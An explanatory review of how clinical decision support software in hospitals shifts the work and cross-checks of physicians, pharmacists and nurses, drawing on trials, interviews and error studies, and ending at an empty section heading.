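# How clinical decision support changes staff roles and the checks that clinicians make

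## What clinical decision support does and which human checks surround it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings, reminders or advice during care. It may warn that a patient is allergic to penicillin, remind a nurse that a blood test is due, or suggest an insulin dose. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates the first such systems to the 1970s and notes that they were seldom used outside universities. Most CDS now runs inside the electronic health record, the computer file that a hospital or practice keeps on each patient. *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice* (Marshall, 2026) describes these tools as a growing part of the digital systems in Britain's National Health Service.

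The term "clinical decision support" has no precise definition. Karsh (2009), in *Clinical Practice Improvement and Redesign*, a white paper for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, counted barcode scanners and even plain electronic order forms, because a form that offers only certain doses already steers the choice. Drug-safety alerts are among the most widespread kinds. Clinicians were already checking one another's work when these alerts were introduced. A physician prescribes, a pharmacist reviews the order, and a nurse gives the drug, so the pharmacist or the nurse can stop the physician's mistake. How much the software improves safety depends partly on whether these clinicians keep checking as they did before.

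### One drug order from prescriber to patient

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, comes into hospital with a urinary infection. A physician orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding.

The physician makes the first check, using memory and the chart, which records the diagnosis, allergies, kidney function and other drugs. Both sources often fail. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, investigated 334 medication errors in two US teaching hospitals and attributed 60% of the errors at the ordering stage to a lack of knowledge about the drug or information about the patient. Their examples include ignorance of this interaction. Software now intervenes at the same stage through computerized order entry, the system in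 which prescribers enter drug, test and treatment orders. Most alerts appear there. The software offers standard doses and warns of allergies, interactions, duplicate drugs and doses too high for a patient's kidneys.

The order then goes to a pharmacist for verification, which means checking an order, or the software's advice about it, against the patient's record or a trusted reference. In US hospitals this happens before the drug reaches the patient, with exceptions for emergencies, and a nurse cannot take a routine drug from the ward's computer-controlled cabinet until the pharmacist has approved it. The pharmacist checks the dose, route, frequency and duration against the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023). Screening software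 checks many of the same things. *The impact of pharmacists' interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process* describes the process at the university hospital in Hamburg, where software automatically checks electronic prescriptions for interactions, dose, duplicates and allergies, and a pharmacist then releases them for packaging. The number of checks on an order can depend on the ward. The hospital's adult intensive care unit uses a different program with only a rudimentary dose check, and pharmacists do not review new prescriptions there daily.

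Pharmacist review also varies by country. At Helsinki University Hospital, pharmacists reviewed only certain orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, mostly after the fact and on weekdays. Shermock and colleagues report that when a new record system arrived there between 2018 and 2021, ordering errors increased and became more visible, experienced nurses became scarce, and physicians and nurses asked for pharmacist verification on weekends too. Before the system arrived, there had been talk that its decision support would replace the pharmacists' medication reviews.

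The nurse makes the last check, traditionally by confirming five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. A barcode scanner now compares the patient and the package with the electronic order. This guards well against picking up the wrong vial, but it does not check whether the order is safe for the patient. If the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin has got this far, it will match the order when scanned, and only a nurse who thinks about the combination will stop it. For infusions, many hospitals add a smart pump, which holds a library of minimum and maximum doses and rates.

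Software also supports decisions after a drug is given. Some hospitals use risk scores that combine vital signs and test results to identify patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or kidney injury. The newest form of support is advice from language models. The 2026 review *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* includes a system called Shennong-Agent, which its developers applied to 1,000 real cases to find dose and interaction errors. The review lists hallucination (producing false statements) as a possible limitation.

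Before clinical decision support was common, nurses caught most of the errors in physicians' orders that were intercepted. Leape and colleagues counted 130 such errors, of which staff intercepted 63: nurses caught 55 and pharmacists eight. Staff intercepted only 2% of the 126 errors that arose when nurses gave the drug, because nobody checked after the nurse. Investigators found these cases through daily ward visits and chart review, so the counts omit errors that left no trace. They also include only errors that injured someone or could have.

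### How an alert is generated

A traditional system follows "if this, then that" rules. Following an earlier taxonomy, Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2013) describe four parts in *Beyond the threshold*: a trigger, input data, an intervention and a set of offered choices. For the woman on warfarin, the trigger is the physician signing the antibiotic order. The software then retrieves the input data, her current drugs, from the record. It looks up warfarin and the antibiotic in its knowledge base, which contains the drug facts, codes and rules used to generate alerts. When it finds an entry for a severe interaction, it displays a message, which is the intervention. The message offers choices such as cancelling the order, picking another antibiotic or continuing with a reason.

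Each part can fail without any sign on the screen. If someone typed "warfarin" into a free-text note but never entered it in the coded drug list, the rule finds no match, and the physician sees the same screen she would see for a safe order. Sutton and colleagues describe a hospital whose software used the coded problem list to find patients who had lost their spleen and prompt staff to vaccinate them. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry on the list.

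The knowledge base also needs constant upkeep. Geisinger, a US health system, built a diabetes adviser that used four input variables to choose among 93 messages. Jones and colleagues, who worked there, note that each added variable makes the advice more specific but multiplies the content that someone has to maintain. A malfunction is any case in which decision support does not work as designed or expected, whether the cause is a missing code, an outdated rule or a faulty software update.

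A learned model replaces the hand-written rules with a statistical pattern that a computer derived from past records. It still takes in patient data and ends in a message, but the model itself usually produces a probability, such as a 12% risk of sepsis in the next few hours, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alert. A pharmacist can look up the interaction behind a rule and judge whether it applies, but many learned models have no such entry to look up, a difficulty that Sutton and colleagues call the black box. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the two methods to support prescription review.

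An interruptive alert halts work until the user responds, while a passive alert appears without stopping work. A hard stop is an alert that the user cannot dismiss alone, and a nearly hard stop can be bypassed only by a slow route, such as calling a pharmacist. Most alerts are weaker and let the prescriber override them, which means going ahead with the order despite the alert. Overriding is often right, because the prescriber may know, for example, that the patient has safely taken two drugs together for years despite a warning that they interact. But frequent overrides can also reflect alert fatigue, in which users who have seen many unimportant alerts pay less attention to all of them, including important ones.

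### How many errors it prevents

Decision support reduces medication errors. *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* (Colin, Octaviany and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine trials and found a 15% lower risk of these errors than with usual care. In the seven trials of clinical decision support, the risk was 20% lower.

The figure comes from nine trials, after three of the original twelve were removed because the results disagreed so strongly. With all twelve, the reduction was 30%, but with a much wider margin of error. The trials also measured different outcomes, from dispensing mistakes to treatment failure in patients on a transplant drug. Fewer errors may not mean fewer injuries. Injuries from medication (adverse drug events) were 23% lower, but only two trials measured them, and the result is compatible with anything from a 45% fall to a 10% rise.

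A broader review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), has the same gap. It found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies of alerts, but only about ten of the studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Eight of the 13 randomized trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, still describe the evidence from everyday practice as mixed.

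### Independent and dependent checks

These averages already include the effects of how people responded to the software, including any checks they dropped. Sutton and colleagues warn that CDS can give the impression that an order no longer needs checking. The underlying habit, called automation bias, is using a system's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It can produce an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, or a commission error, which is acting on a system's wrong warning or advice. Studies of simulated prescribing have measured both.

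US regulation depends on clinicians not relying too heavily on the software. A 2016 law exempts some decision support from medical device rules, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. FDA is still concerned that people may rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

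A check is independent if the person making it does not rely on the result of an earlier check. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, describes a nurse who holds up a syringe, says that it contains five units of insulin and asks a colleague to confirm. This check is not independent because the colleague now expects to see five units.

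Independence matters because the miss rates of independent checks multiply. In *Double-Checking*, David U (2003) gives the example of a pharmacy that makes an error in 5% of prescriptions and a second person who overlooks 5% of those errors, so 0.25% of prescriptions (5% of 5%) go out wrong.

The same arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how software can reduce or increase the errors that get through. Suppose that a pharmacist and a nurse each catch 80% of bad orders, independently. The pharmacist misses 20%, the nurse misses 20% of those, and 4% get through. Now add software that also catches 80%, and assume that prescribers correct every order it flags. If both people check as before, 0.8% get through. But if they start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign of safety, and each catches only 40% of the errors the software misses, then 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2%, get through, which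 is worse than having no software. The software reduces the errors that get through only if each person catches more than about 55% of those it misses.

In general, let *s* be the share of bad orders that the software flags and the prescriber then corrects. Let *p* and *n* be the catch rates of pharmacist and nurse without software, and *p′* and *n′* their rates on the errors that reach them once it is running. The software reduces the errors that reach patients only if

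(1 − *s*)(1 − *p′*)(1 − *n′*) < (1 − *p*)(1 − *n*).

If both people had the same catch rate *h* before, the break-even rate afterwards is 1 − (1 − *h*)/√(1 − *s*). Overrides make the condition harder to meet. If prescribers dismiss half of the correct warnings in the example, *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the pharmacist and nurse must each catch about 74% of the remaining errors to break even. The formula leaves out commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong alert and changes a correct order.

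If staff catch few of the errors that the software misses, that does not necessarily mean they have become less careful, because some errors are hard for anyone to catch. David U distinguishes slips that arise in one person's mind, which a colleague will rarely repeat, from errors with an outside cause, such as a badly printed label, which can mislead both people. He reprints the case of a pharmacist who correctly calculated an infant's interferon dose as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL. A second pharmacist recalculated the dose, also got 0.068 mL, and misread the 0.68 on the screen as the number he expected.

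Shared blind spots of this kind reduce the benefit of software, but they cannot increase the number of errors that get through. If people check exactly as before and no wrong alert misleads them, those errors are a subset of the original 4%. Without misleading alerts, the total can rise to 7.2% only if someone checks less.

Researchers have used very different methods to study how decision support changes roles and checks. Interviews and observation show how work moved between professions and why, but they don't provide catch rates. Counts of the errors that pharmacists and nurses intercept do, though seldom for the same ward with and without software. With an incident report, researchers can trace one error through every check that missed it, but errors that nobody reported are left out. System logs and audits reveal rules that have stopped working or gone out of date, often long before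 any user complains. Override records show how often prescribers dismiss alerts but reveal little about whether they read them. In simulated prescribing and experiments with AI advice, researchers know the right answer because they plant the errors themselves, but the patients are invented and the participants know they are being watched. Trials in working hospitals come closest to measuring harm, but most count prescriptions rather than injuries.

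## Interviews and observation: how the work of physicians, pharmacists and nurses shifted

Much of the checking in a hospital is not officially assigned to anyone. A clerk who copies an order may ask about an odd dose, and a nurse who meets a physician in the corridor may mention that the patient refused a drug. No form records these exchanges, so if software ends them, the loss does not appear in the statistics. Researchers learn about these exchanges by watching clinicians work and asking them what has changed.

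For *Some unintended consequences of clinical decision support systems* (2007), Joan Ash of Oregon Health & Science University and colleagues from several disciplines collected qualitative data on unintended effects of computerized order entry and sorted the effects into nine types. These include extra work for clinicians, changed communication, shifts in power and overdependence on the technology. Decision support had contributed to all nine. The team then found six themes in 47 examples that involved decision support. Three concern the content of decision support, which eliminates or shifts human roles, is hard to keep current and is sometimes inappropriate. The other three concern how it appears to the user: rigidity, alert fatigue and the potential for errors.

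The team came across the 47 cases rather than sampling orders, so the cases can't be used to calculate a rate. Earlier work has the same limit. *The Safety and Quality of Decision Support Systems* (2006) recounts that Ash and others combined qualitative studies from three countries in 2004 and gave anecdotal accounts of new, machine-related errors. In one, a user picks the wrong drug from a scroll-down list where two similar names are next to each other. The 2004 paper divided errors into those of entering and retrieving information and those of communication and coordination. The 2007 themes also include changes that are not in themselves errors, such as a rule that replaces a person. The rule may work well and still remove someone who used to notice other things.

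### Checks that nobody had assigned

Lost roles come under "content", probably because a rule contains knowledge that a person used to apply. Once a hospital installs the rule, colleagues stop asking that person, and somebody else has to keep the rule up to date.

The ward clerk is the simplest case. With paper orders, a physician wrote the order in the chart, a clerk copied it onto a request form or medication sheet, and a nurse compared the copy with the original. Hospitals wanted to get rid of copying partly because it introduced mistakes, but a clerk who had copied thousands of orders could also notice when one looked strange and ask about it. Computerized order entry sends the order straight to the pharmacy, which removes both the copying errors and the clerk's questions. Because asking those questions was never part of the clerk's job description, nobody plans a replacement for them.

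At the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a rule-based system took over the work of a dedicated nurse, who had screened charts by hand to find patients with congestive heart failure. According to *Analysis of a failed clinical decision support system for management of congestive heart failure*, the system detected 79% of the patients it should have, but only 11% of its positive results were correct. It issued multiple alerts for 74% of patients, and for 63% physicians did not respond the first time. Many of the alerts concerned patients whose main illness was something else, which a nurse can tell by reading the notes. The hospital eventually withdrew the system, though the failure helped it find a method that worked.

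People also lost occasions to talk. *Categorizing the unintended sociotechnical consequences of computerized provider order entry* (Ash, Sittig and Dykstra, 2007) draws on seven months of fieldwork in four large outpatient clinics, where a team observed 13 clinicians and interviewed 12 people. Staff there learned of a new order from the hum of the printer rather than from the physician. A nurse can question a physician who hands over an order in person, but has to go and find the physician to ask about a printed one. The clinics also gained some checks. Clinicians now had to double-check their orders, and one patient sitting beside the physician found an error in the medication list. The study had no control group and all four clinics had the same management, so it cannot show whether the new checks made up for the lost ones.

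### Twenty-two error risks at one hospital

The best-known study of this kind, *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005), began as a study of stress and prescribing errors among hospital doctors in training, known in the US as house staff. Interviews raised the possibility that the ordering software might itself cause errors, and the team then added questions about it to a survey. Researchers who had started with a fixed questionnaire would probably have missed this possibility.

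Between 2002 and 2004, the team held five focus groups and 32 one-on-one interviews at a 750-bed teaching hospital with house staff, senior physicians, nurses, and pharmacy and technology leaders. They followed four house staff, three senior physicians and nine nurses at work, and watched three pharmacists review orders. Almost 90% of eligible house staff (261 people) filled in the survey.

The result was a list of 22 ways in which the system made medication errors more likely. Ten came from scattered information. For example, the hospital required approval for antibiotics, usually for three days at a time, and a sticker on the paper chart reminded physicians to renew it. House staff were by then working from the electronic chart, so they missed the sticker and the antibiotic lapsed. The other twelve came from screens and rules that did not fit the way people worked. Seeing all of one patient's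 drugs could take 20 screens. In another case, a drug to prevent organ rejection was not on the hospital's standard list, so it had to be entered in a separate part of the screen. The order never reached the pharmacy, and staff overlooked it for six days. This is an example of the rigidity that Ash's team described.

Few of the 22 involve decision support in the narrow sense. The system gave allergy notices, but warnings about drug interactions appeared only on the pharmacy's own computer. The study mainly documents the ordering system into which hospitals later put most of their alerts.

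According to the abstract, three quarters of house staff observed each of these risks, indicating that they occurred weekly or more often. The published table shows lower frequencies. For the eight risks it lists, between 51% and 92% of house staff had seen the problem at all in the past three months, with an average of about 74%. The share who saw it at least a few times a week ranged from 22%, for delays in cancelling a drug, to 55%, for difficulty in ordering drugs that the system did not list. Even by these lower figures, many doctors at the hospital met these problems routinely. However, the figures are based on doctors' recollections of risky situations. The team did not count errors that reached patients, and it noted that the hospital's pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%.

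The study's obvious weakness is that it covers one hospital with an old system. The software, called TDS, had run there since 1997, mostly on single-colour, pre-Windows screens. Better software might have removed many of the 22 risks without changing who did what. Koppel and colleagues conceded that some of the risks might not apply elsewhere, but argued that TDS had held as much as 60% of the market and that they had no reason to think it was worse than its competitors. They attributed the problems to poor design and integration, which they said were not unique to one product.

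The market share is evidence that the hospital was not unusual in 2005, but not that the findings still hold. Later evidence suggests that some do. Veninga, in a 2013 master's thesis on the University of Pennsylvania Health System, found no evidence that the organisation had fixed problems identified in a study two years earlier. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) provides a stronger comparison. Khan interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which uses a modern commercial record system. House staff in Koppel's study had complained that allergy notices arrived only after they had placed the order. Screens have improved in the twenty years since, but members of the Boston committees that approve alerts said that the record system still made it hard to offer the right dose for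 a patient's age and kidney function at the start, so it too warned clinicians only after they had ordered the wrong one.

Neither study can show whether the systems reduce errors overall. Koppel's team acknowledged that they had no comparison with paper orders. After their fieldwork, Ash and her colleagues surveyed hospitals nationally because nobody had yet measured how widespread the problems were (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007, *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences*). When the results came out, Ash told Imaging Technology News (2007) that the team had heard that the systems "are stopping far more errors than they are causing". That is hearsay from people who ran or used the systems, but it agrees with the pooled trials. The interviews add an account of how a particular check disappeared, and so indicate where to look for the errors that remain.

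### Physicians: more typing and more alerts

Order entry made physicians do work that clerks, nurses and pharmacists had done, or that nobody had needed to do. At the hospital Koppel studied, a software change required house staff to name the fluid in which each antibiotic should be dissolved, although many did not know which combinations were unsafe. When a patient went to surgery, the system cancelled all previous drug orders. The surgeon then re-ordered the drugs, a recovery nurse "activated" the orders, and the surgeon had to reactivate each drug individually. Surgical residents admitted that they sometimes forgot. In the clinics that Ash's team observed, physicians complained of being busier, and a nurse noticed them working through lunch.

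A few of these tasks also changed what physicians checked. The ordering screen listed each drug in the sizes the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen displayed 10 mg, and some house staff took this for the usual or the smallest effective dose. In the survey, 73% said they had used the display within the past three months to find a low dose for a drug they did not often prescribe, and 82% had used it to find the range of doses. Nobody had designed the display as advice, but a large majority of the doctors used it in place of a real reference, which is an early and well-described example of automation bias.

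Answering alerts is the other new task, and it tends to fall to junior staff. Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, followed 14 specialty teams (46 doctors) on their rounds. Senior doctors had great influence over what the team prescribed but rarely used the ordering system. An alert during the round therefore usually reaches a junior doctor who is entering someone else's decision. To act on it, the junior has to interrupt a senior doctor and question that decision in front of the team and perhaps the patient, so the junior may not raise the warning even when it is correct.

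The Boston interviews have the same slant. Among the people who receive alerts, Khan spoke to nine residents and five advanced practice clinicians (such as nurse practitioners, who can write orders) but only one senior hospital physician. Some found the warnings about interactions and allergies helpful, even though these often did not change what they did. They would accept false alarms, and even a hard stop, if the danger was serious enough, but they complained that the system interrupted them in the same way for serious and trivial matters. Several singled out the sepsis alert, and one could not recall ever catching a new case because of it. Clinicians who were busy writing admission orders said they clicked through whatever appeared.

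Some alerts give physicians tasks that another profession could do. One Boston clinician described an alert that fires when a patient has a central line, a tube into a large vein, but no order for antiseptic wipes, and asked why, "for the love of God," a nurse could not order them. On the hospital's system, the person who writes orders has to clear nearly every such alert. The physician therefore gains a clerical task, a nurse who knows the patient needs the wipes cannot order them, and the alert competes for attention with one about a dangerous drug.

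Khan also interviewed seven people who approve, build or maintain alerts. They said that safety leaders feared a missed warning much more than an unnecessary one, which is one reason there are so many alerts. A committee member described the attitude of some counterparts as "we don't trust the [end-user] to do the right thing", and found it very frustrating. Another reason is that alerts cost less than staff. To make sure that someone compares the drugs a patient takes at home with those they take in hospital, a hospital can train pharmacy technicians to help, or install an alert that keeps reminding the physician until the box is ticked. The interviewees said that leaders usually preferred the alert.

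These were small, self-selected groups. About 444 clinicians received the first invitation and four accepted. The other eleven came through colleagues who thought they might be interested. People with strong feelings about alerts were probably more likely to agree, and the interviewer was a physician senior to most of those she interviewed. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many clinicians distrust alerts. These problems have less effect on its description of how the hospital approves and retires alerts, which came from people who do that work and who were, if anything, criticising their own process.

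### Pharmacists: the check that others rely on

Physicians left more of the checking to pharmacists, according to Koppel's interviews. House staff said that because allergy notices appeared after the order, they were inclined to ignore them and count on the pharmacist to catch a real allergy. They also said they ignored the notices because they had many orders to enter, cancelling and re-entering a drug was a nuisance, and the allergy information was often false. Koppel and colleagues describe this as an implicit shift of responsibility to pharmacists. The paper does not report whether pharmacists knew that physicians had stopped checking the notices.

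This is a clear way that an added warning can weaken an existing check. Before the software, a physician who overlooked an allergy had forgotten about it. Afterwards, the physician could see a notice, dismiss it and feel that two more safeguards remained, the pharmacist and the pharmacist's computer. If the pharmacist then assumes that the physician must have had a reason for dismissing the notice, neither has checked independently. The evidence about physicians comes from what house staff said about themselves. The pharmacist's assumption is a possibility that interviews with pharmacists could explore, but only a count of intercepted errors can test whether it weakens the check.

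Pharmacists also had to telephone house staff about questionable orders, because only the pharmacy's computer warned of interactions and lifetime dose limits. Both groups said the calls caused tension. The calls took time and interrupted doctors who might be in the middle of another order. Pharmacists caught many of the unsafe antibiotic mixtures that house staff ordered under the new rule about fluids, but Koppel's team found that catching them was time-consuming and not guaranteed.

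In the Boston system, a clinician who orders a drug despite a recorded allergy can write a note to the pharmacy explaining why. One of the clinicians whom Khan interviewed said that the alert came up again because the software did not take the note into account. The pharmacist can use the explanation, but it does not correct the record. Many of these allergies are not real. Opioids commonly cause itching, and if someone once entered that as an allergy, a physician has to dismiss the warning with every later opioid order. Another clinician mentioned patients with a listed allergy to acetaminophen (paracetamol) who had taken it six times during their last stay. Correcting the list would help everyone who opens the record afterwards, but it takes longer than dismissing the alert, and the software requires only the dismissal.

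### The new work of maintaining rules

Decision support created the job of keeping its rules up to date, which had no real equivalent when orders were written on paper. A pharmacist who learns that a guideline has changed can apply it to the next order, but the software keeps showing the old advice until someone rewrites the rule. In 2007, Ash's team identified keeping rules current as one of the three difficulties with decision support content.

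Hospitals have generally given this job to committees. PSQH, a trade magazine on patient safety, reported in 2008 that physicians or nurse analysts in the information systems department operate the tools, while physician leaders, and to some extent pharmacists, own and lead the process. In Cleveland Clinic's *Fighting Alert Fatigue to Improve Patient Safety and Standardization of Care*, two physicians explain that they lead a group of clinicians from several professions that regularly reviews the tools. The four committee members Khan interviewed in Boston were two pharmacists and two nurses. The software gave these few clinicians authority they did not have before, because a pharmacist who edits a rule influences thousands of orders, not just the next one, and colleagues on the wards have to work with the edited rule.

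The work is slow. In Boston, a proposed change may wait a month for one committee's next meeting, then go on to another committee or to the chief medical officer's staff. When the hospital updated its policy on the contrast fluid used in scans, someone had to check every related alert against it, which took months. Meanwhile, clinicians could receive advice that no longer matched the policy. The information systems employee whom Khan interviewed admitted that the team had "probably slacked a bit" on reviewing alerts after they went live, and wanted time to check after six months whether each one was worth keeping.

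Retiring an alert is harder than adding one. The Boston team meets every month to review alerts that clinicians almost never accept, usually 1% of the time or less. It takes some of these back to the committee that approved them, which is often reluctant to give them up. This process removes zero to two alerts a month, out of thousands. At two a month, removing 2,000 alerts would take more than 80 years. The committees have also become wary of approving new alerts because there are already too many, so a useful new warning may have to wait because of old ones that clinicians rarely accept.

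Part of the trouble is that clinicians and administrators judge alerts differently. Clinicians called an alert successful if it changed a patient's treatment. According to the people who maintain alerts, the wider administration counted an alert as successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information. By that standard, the sepsis alert that never gives a physician new information is a success. The information systems employee considered a 20% acceptance rate very good. The only organised way Khan and Schnipper found for users to give feedback was a comment box, and one physician leader described the comments as mostly very angry. The hospital tests new alerts for a few weeks by recording when they would have fired without displaying them, which catches many faults before anyone sees the alerts, but it does much less to find out how well an alert is working two years later.

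Cost partly explains this. Khan and Schnipper cite a study that put the cost of creating 94 new drug alerts at between $23,694 and $48,668, plus 10–20% a year for maintenance. Maintaining the set therefore costs about $2,400 to $9,700 a year, which is not a large sum for a hospital but excludes the hours that clinicians spend in committee. Many hospitals avoid the cost of writing alerts by buying them in bundles. Most of the alerts in Boston came from outside vendors and did not distinguish between critical and minor warnings. Vendors want complete lists so that they can't be blamed for omissions, and hospitals then lack the staff, and in some cases the technical means, to trim them.

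### Nurses: records, risk scores and the right to disagree

Nurses supply much of the information that decision support uses, often when they are least able to stop and type. To record one round of drugs at the hospital Koppel studied, a nurse had to break off, find a free terminal, log on, open the patient's record and enter the time of each drug separately. If the patient had been out of the room, the nurse had to scroll through several more screens to record why the drug was not given. Nurses reported that they recorded up to 60% of drugs at the end of the shift, or that a nurse manager recorded them afterwards, entering many with a single command.

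The record then looked complete, but its times were wrong. Physicians knew this, so when they needed the real time of a dose, for example of an antibiotic whose blood level they had to measure, they asked the nurse. This check was sensible, but it interrupted both of them, and software cannot do it. In the Boston interviews two decades later, physician leaders named late charting as one reason accurate alerts were hard to build. They said staff often enter abnormal vital signs after the event, so an alert that depends on them arrives late or fires for a problem the team has already treated. Late charting may partly explain why clinicians say the sepsis alert gives them no new information.

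A newer task for nurses is responding to risk scores calculated by a statistical model. When a patient's risk of sepsis or of a fall rises, a nurse goes to the bedside, whether or not the nurse was already worried about that patient. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, says there are so many false alarms that "it's hard to even tell when it's accurate". Nurses have to see the patient to check an alarm, and each false one leaves them less time for other patients. After hospitals across the United States had adopted a sepsis model from Epic, the record-system company, evaluations found it substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found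 better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better.

Nurses also tend to have less power over a score than physicians have over an alert that they can override. In a 2024 survey by the union National Nurses United, reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions of outcomes, complications or discharge needs said that they could not change the scores to reflect their judgment. Aretha Morgan, an emergency nurse in New York and a board member of the state nurses' association, said that employers were using these technologies "to erode our ability to practice our clinical judgment". National Nurses United campaigns against such tools. Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals* contrasts its position with that of many other American unions, which do not reject AI but want workers to have a say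 in how employers introduce it. The 40% figure therefore comes from one side of a dispute, but whether a nurse can edit a score is a fact about the software, so opinion influences the answers less than it would on a question about trust.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) makes the broadest case that these tools have changed the job. Wells and Park wrote it for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy and research organisation that is critical of the AI industry and describes its own health research as "action-oriented" (*Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio*). The report opens with a night shift in which Susan, a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, deals with at least eight kinds of AI. While she is with one patient, a remote "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, interrupts to send her to another who may fall. Later she checks AI-written chart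 summaries and AI-generated orders for errors and suggests corrections.

Wells and Park compiled an inventory of tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then examined three of them: a scheduling system, a patient monitor and Epic's charting software. They argue that hospitals are introducing AI in a rapid, haphazard and seemingly covert way, and that nurses often receive no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. Much of this lies outside decision support; the scheduling system, for example, gives no advice about patients. More relevant is the example of Susan, a composite nurse who spends hours correcting summaries and orders. In the older accounts, software checked what people had written, whereas Susan checks what software has written, and she may have less time to do so than clinicians had to write orders on paper. Because she is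 a composite, her shift shows only what nurses say can happen. It's possible that no nurse has experienced all of it in one night, and the report cannot establish how many have experienced any part of it.

Nurse leaders and hospitals give a more favourable account, but their evidence is no stronger. UCLA Health presents AI tools as a way to reduce burnout and paperwork. A small group of selected volunteer nurses is piloting one tool, which summarises patient records, and sending comments to Epic. A project spokeswoman says that AI will never take away the critical thinking that nursing requires. The hospital is describing its own project, and only those volunteers have used the tool so far. Michelle Collins, dean of nursing at Loyola University, takes a middle view in the Indianapolis Business Journal article. She says that software will miss facial expressions and smells that nurses routinely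 notice, but that people are not perfect either and it "would be foolish to turn our back on this completely".

According to the trade publication HIT Consultant, the American Nurses Association accepts the tools on the conditions that nurses have final authority in all care decisions and understand how a system arrives at its output. The first condition is hard to meet when software does not let a nurse correct a score. She can disregard the score and act on what she sees at the bedside, but it stays in the record, and the nurse on the next shift will see it without the first nurse's reasons for thinking it wrong.

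## Measured checks: what pharmacists and nurses still catch

House staff who dismissed allergy notices told Koppel's interviewers that they counted on the pharmacist to catch a real allergy. To find out whether pharmacists do, researchers need both the share of orders that pharmacists stop or change and the catch rate, which is the share of all bad orders that pharmacists stop. Hospital records usually contain the first. The catch rate is harder to obtain because someone also has to find the bad orders that the pharmacist approved.

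### How pharmacists verify orders

Pharmacists can verify a routine order in seconds, and they change very few. Ojha, Anderson and colleagues followed 13,404 orders for ten common drugs at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, over five days in April 2022 (*Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*). The drugs included paracetamol, several laxatives, potassium chloride and the antipsychotic haloperidol. Pharmacists spent a median of ten seconds on an order and approved 98% of them. The other 271 (2%) were rejected, changed or cancelled, and prescribers made some of the cancellations.

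Ten seconds is too short for a pharmacist to check everything they are supposed to, but it may be enough for a familiar laxative that the physician picked from a preset list. Ojha and colleagues point out that such lists can use decision support to account for the patient's circumstances before the order reaches the pharmacy, which leaves less to review. A pharmacist who approves an order quickly for that reason is relying on an earlier check, so the second check is not independent. The timings don't show how often this happens, because they run from the previous approval, or from when the pharmacist opened the queue, and don't distinguish reading from clicking.

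Workload also affects how well pharmacists check orders. Pharmacists in Houston studied a year of orders at a large medical centre, where 50 pharmacists handled more than 1.9 million. According to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs*, the risk of error was highest when a pharmacist verified more than 400 orders in a shift, which is more than one every 72 seconds over eight hours. The study found 92 verification errors, or about one in 20,000 orders, but it counted only errors that someone had noticed and reported, so the true number was almost certainly higher.

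A more direct test is to give pharmacists prescriptions that experts have already judged. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 213 prescriptions from a Shanghai hospital. Senior pharmacists judged 62 of them inappropriate, mostly because a drug did not fit the recorded diagnosis. Two junior pharmacists, working without software, caught 34 of the 62 (55%). They spent more than two minutes on each prescription, and most prescriptions listed only one to three drugs.

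The juniors had one or two years of experience and reviewed the prescriptions after the event, so experienced staff on a ward might do better. A mismatched diagnosis may also be a mistake in the record rather than a danger to the patient. Even so, 55% is well below the 80% assumed in the worked example, and suggests that the check physicians rely on can be weak before any software affects it.

### Automatic verification and the orders it lets through

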